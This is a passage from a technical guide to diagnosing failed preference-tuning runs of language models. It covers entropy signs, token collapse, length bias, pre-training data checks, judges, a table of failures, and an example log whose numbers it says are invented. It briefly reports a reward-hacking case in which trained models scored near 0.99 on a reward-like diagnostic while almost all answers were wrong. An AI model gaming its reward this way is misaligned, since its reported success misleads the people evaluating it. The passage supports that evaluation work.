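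The variety of words across prompts kept growing even after the entropy reversed direction. Varied vocabulary therefore doesn't prove that a run is working, since the new words may be irrelevant.

The hinge runs on UltraFeedback failed differently. Their entropy kept rising while the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens fell, so sampling picked unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model switch language in the middle of an answer. They did not see this drop in probability on the private dataset.

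The evidence for both signs consists of curves that turn at about the same time. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when the entropy falls below a threshold but do not give one. They also describe the maximum entropy as 1, but the formula gives 3.32 bits for ten equally likely tokens, so readers cannot safely compare their own values with those in the plots.

Later work supports part of this account. In the 17 UltraFeedback runs, Li and colleagues measured how much of the probability lost by other tokens went to the untuned model's ten most likely tokens. This share correlated with the win rate at +0.74 under Skywork and +0.87 under ArmoRM. Shi and colleagues instead used the ten most likely tokens of the model in training. The untuned model's top ten are better for detecting collapse, because in a model that has collapsed onto "textt", they hold almost none of the probability, while the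 current top ten hold nearly all of it. These runs don't test whether a turn in entropy marks the peak in quality.

Entropy is also a common warning sign in reinforcement learning. *DAPO* (2025) recommends keeping it within a range, because very low entropy stops a model from exploring and very high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetition.

### Before training

The checks that use the least compute need no training. One uses the CHES score to find pairs whose two answers the model represents almost identically. For safety data, counting the pairs that contain two refusals may be enough.

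A classifier that uses only formatting and a rule that always picks the longer answer show how often shortcuts alone can identify the chosen answer in a pair. Their accuracy is also a baseline for the reward accuracy in the training log. If the longer answer was chosen in 64% of pairs, a reward accuracy of 66% may reflect little besides length.

The reference gap shows which pairs the starting model ranks wrongly and how far the loss must fall to correct each ranking. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones, which tended to have clearer labels. A large negative gap is therefore a reason to inspect a pair, but not to delete it automatically.

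Finally, a judge should compare the chosen answers with the starting model's own answers on a few hundred prompts from the preference data. The result shows whether the chosen answers' probability should rise or fall during training.

### During training

The most useful addition to a standard log is separate plots of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers on held-out pairs. Yuan and colleagues, who proposed HyPO, also track the gap between the two on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, because DPO's margin can be positive while the trained model still ranks the pair wrongly.

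Every few hundred updates, the developer can also sample the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and use them to measure the average length and the entropy. The average log-ratio of these answers estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference, which the fixed pairs cannot do.

The shared hidden-state shift is worth tracking when the loss averages over tokens, because collapse is a real danger with such losses. Computing the shift requires only the starting model, the current checkpoint and a few dozen answers. In seven of the nine models that Li and colleagues followed closely, the token that eventually took over was among the eight with the largest bonus before it took over, in one case 1,200 updates earlier. They found this in completed runs, and nobody has yet shown how many false alarms this measurement would raise during a live run.

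### After training

Somebody should read the samples, including any text after the point where the answer should have ended, because automatic repetition counts miss some collapses and don't detect strings of unrelated words at all. The starting model can also be used to score the samples, and a large change in their likelihood in either direction is suspicious. Strings of unrelated words are very unlikely under the starting model, but in these experiments samples from models that had collapsed onto one token were often more likely than normal text.

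The judge should differ from the reward model that labelled the training pairs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) illustrates why, using legal-reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Its diagnostic score shared features with the training reward. The score ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training, but afterwards almost every answer scored near 0.99 even though almost all were wrong.

Independent judges can disagree about the same run. The per-token ranking run that updated all the weights had collapsed onto a bare space, yet it won 45% of comparisons under ArmoRM and 24% under Skywork. Adding a second judge takes little work, and reading a few samples would have shown that the run had failed.

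Win rates on chat prompts leave out much of what a model can do. The developer should also test abilities that the preference data did not target, particularly on tasks that require short answers in a strict format, and score the answers with both a strict and a flexible rule. Refusal tests need both harmful and harmless requests, because preference tuning can increase or decrease refusals.

### Matching the signs to a cause

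The table lists the most likely cause of each failure in the experiments so far. Several failures can occur in the same run, so a matching signature is a reason to run the test but isn't enough for a diagnosis.

| Failure | Signature | Likeliest cause | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful displacement | Chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, and correct answers or refusals become rarer | Pairs that are too similar | Measure refusals or accuracy, then retrain without the most similar pairs |
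| Growing length | Samples get much longer, and reward accuracy is high mainly where the chosen answer is longer | Longer chosen answers, with a loss that sums over tokens | Split reward accuracy by which answer is longer |
| Style shortcut | Very high reward accuracy early on, with flat benchmark scores | Different writers for chosen and rejected answers | Train a classifier on formatting alone |
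| Imitation of weak answers | Chosen answers gain probability while the win rate falls | Chosen answers worse than the model's own | Have a judge compare the two |
| Collapse onto one token | Both answers lose many nats per token, and one token gains a large bonus everywhere | A per-token loss with a small beta, or very long training | Sample long texts and list the tokens with the largest bonuses |
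| Unrelated words | Few repetitions, but samples very unlikely under the starting model | A per-token loss, especially on a model without SFT | Read samples from an earlier checkpoint |
| Lost abilities | Stable chosen answers, with lower scores on other tasks | Strong pressure on rejected answers, or narrow data | Test short tasks in a strict format |
| Shrinking variety | Each round's answers to a prompt become more alike | A reference model that follows the trained model | Sample one prompt many times in every round |

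### One log and two possible diagnoses

Suppose a developer tunes a chat model using DPO with a beta of 0.1. The answers in the held-out pairs average 200 tokens, and the chosen answer is longer in 60% of pairs. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Measurement | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Reward accuracy | – | 68% | 74% | 79% |
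| Margin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Change in chosen answers, nats | 0 | −4 | −15 | −40 |
| Change in rejected answers, nats | 0 | −8 | −23 | −52 |
| Entropy over ten tokens, bits | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Average sample length, tokens | 250 | 270 | 285 | 290 |

The loss, accuracy and margin improve throughout the run. The other rows suggest trouble after step 400, when the log-probability of the chosen answers falls by another 25 nats and the entropy drops. Samples have also become 16% longer, so the model may have learned to prefer length. The other possible explanation is harmful displacement.

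Splitting the reward accuracy by length helps to decide between them. At step 600, the developer finds an accuracy of 80% on pairs with a longer chosen answer and 77% on the rest, or 79% overall. A model that relied on length might reach the same overall accuracy with 95% and 55%, so length explains little of what this model has learned. The timing also supports this conclusion, because 35 of the 40 extra tokens had appeared by step 400, before the entropy fell.

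Displacement fits the log better, but a healthy run could have produced the same log. To find out whether the displacement did harm, the developer has an outside judge compare samples from each checkpoint with the starting model's answers to 300 prompts. The tuned model wins 58% of comparisons at step 200, 57% at step 400 and 44% at step 600. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the first two are indistinguishable, but the drop to 44% is unlikely to be chance. The log-probability of the chosen answers had already fallen by 11 nats between steps 200 and 400 without measurable harm.

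The developer should keep the checkpoint from step 200, which is as good as the one from step 400 and has drifted less. Before the next run, it would help to check how the 40-nat drop is spread across tokens. It could be 0.2 nats on each of 200 tokens or 8 nats on each of five. Im and colleagues found that a few large drops account for much of DPO's displacement. Removing the most similar pairs or adding a likelihood term would be a sensible next experiment, but a length penalty would target the wrong problem.

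### Which thresholds have evidence

Few of these measurements come with a cut-off that a developer can safely copy to another run.

| Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|
| A pair that starts $c$ nats in the wrong order needs a DPO loss below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$ | Exact, from the formula |
| No single token takes over while the shift's median dose is below 1 | Held in all 510 snapshots, but a dose above 1 does not always lead to collapse |
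| Stop when the entropy turns down | A trend in DPO and IPO runs on two models, with no numerical cut-off |
| Stop within the first quarter of a pass | Pythia summarisation runs with a small beta |
| Keep only the 5% to 15% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | One small refusal dataset |
| Stop at a fixed margin or a fixed fall in the chosen answers | A rule of thumb without support |

Numerical entropy limits are particularly hard to transfer between models. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) flags models whose entropy is below 0.18 nats before reinforcement learning, a limit it set using one family of Qwen models. For other models, it claims only that lower entropy predicts worse results, not that the same limit applies.

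A fixed limit on the margin can't reliably identify a failing run because models fail at very different margins. In the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, a single token began to take over at margins of 13 to 27 nats per token in OLMo-3, but only at 44 to 59 in OLMo-2. A fixed limit on how far the chosen answers' log-probability falls would work no better. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, it fell by almost the same amount in a run that undid many of a model's refusals and in one that did not.
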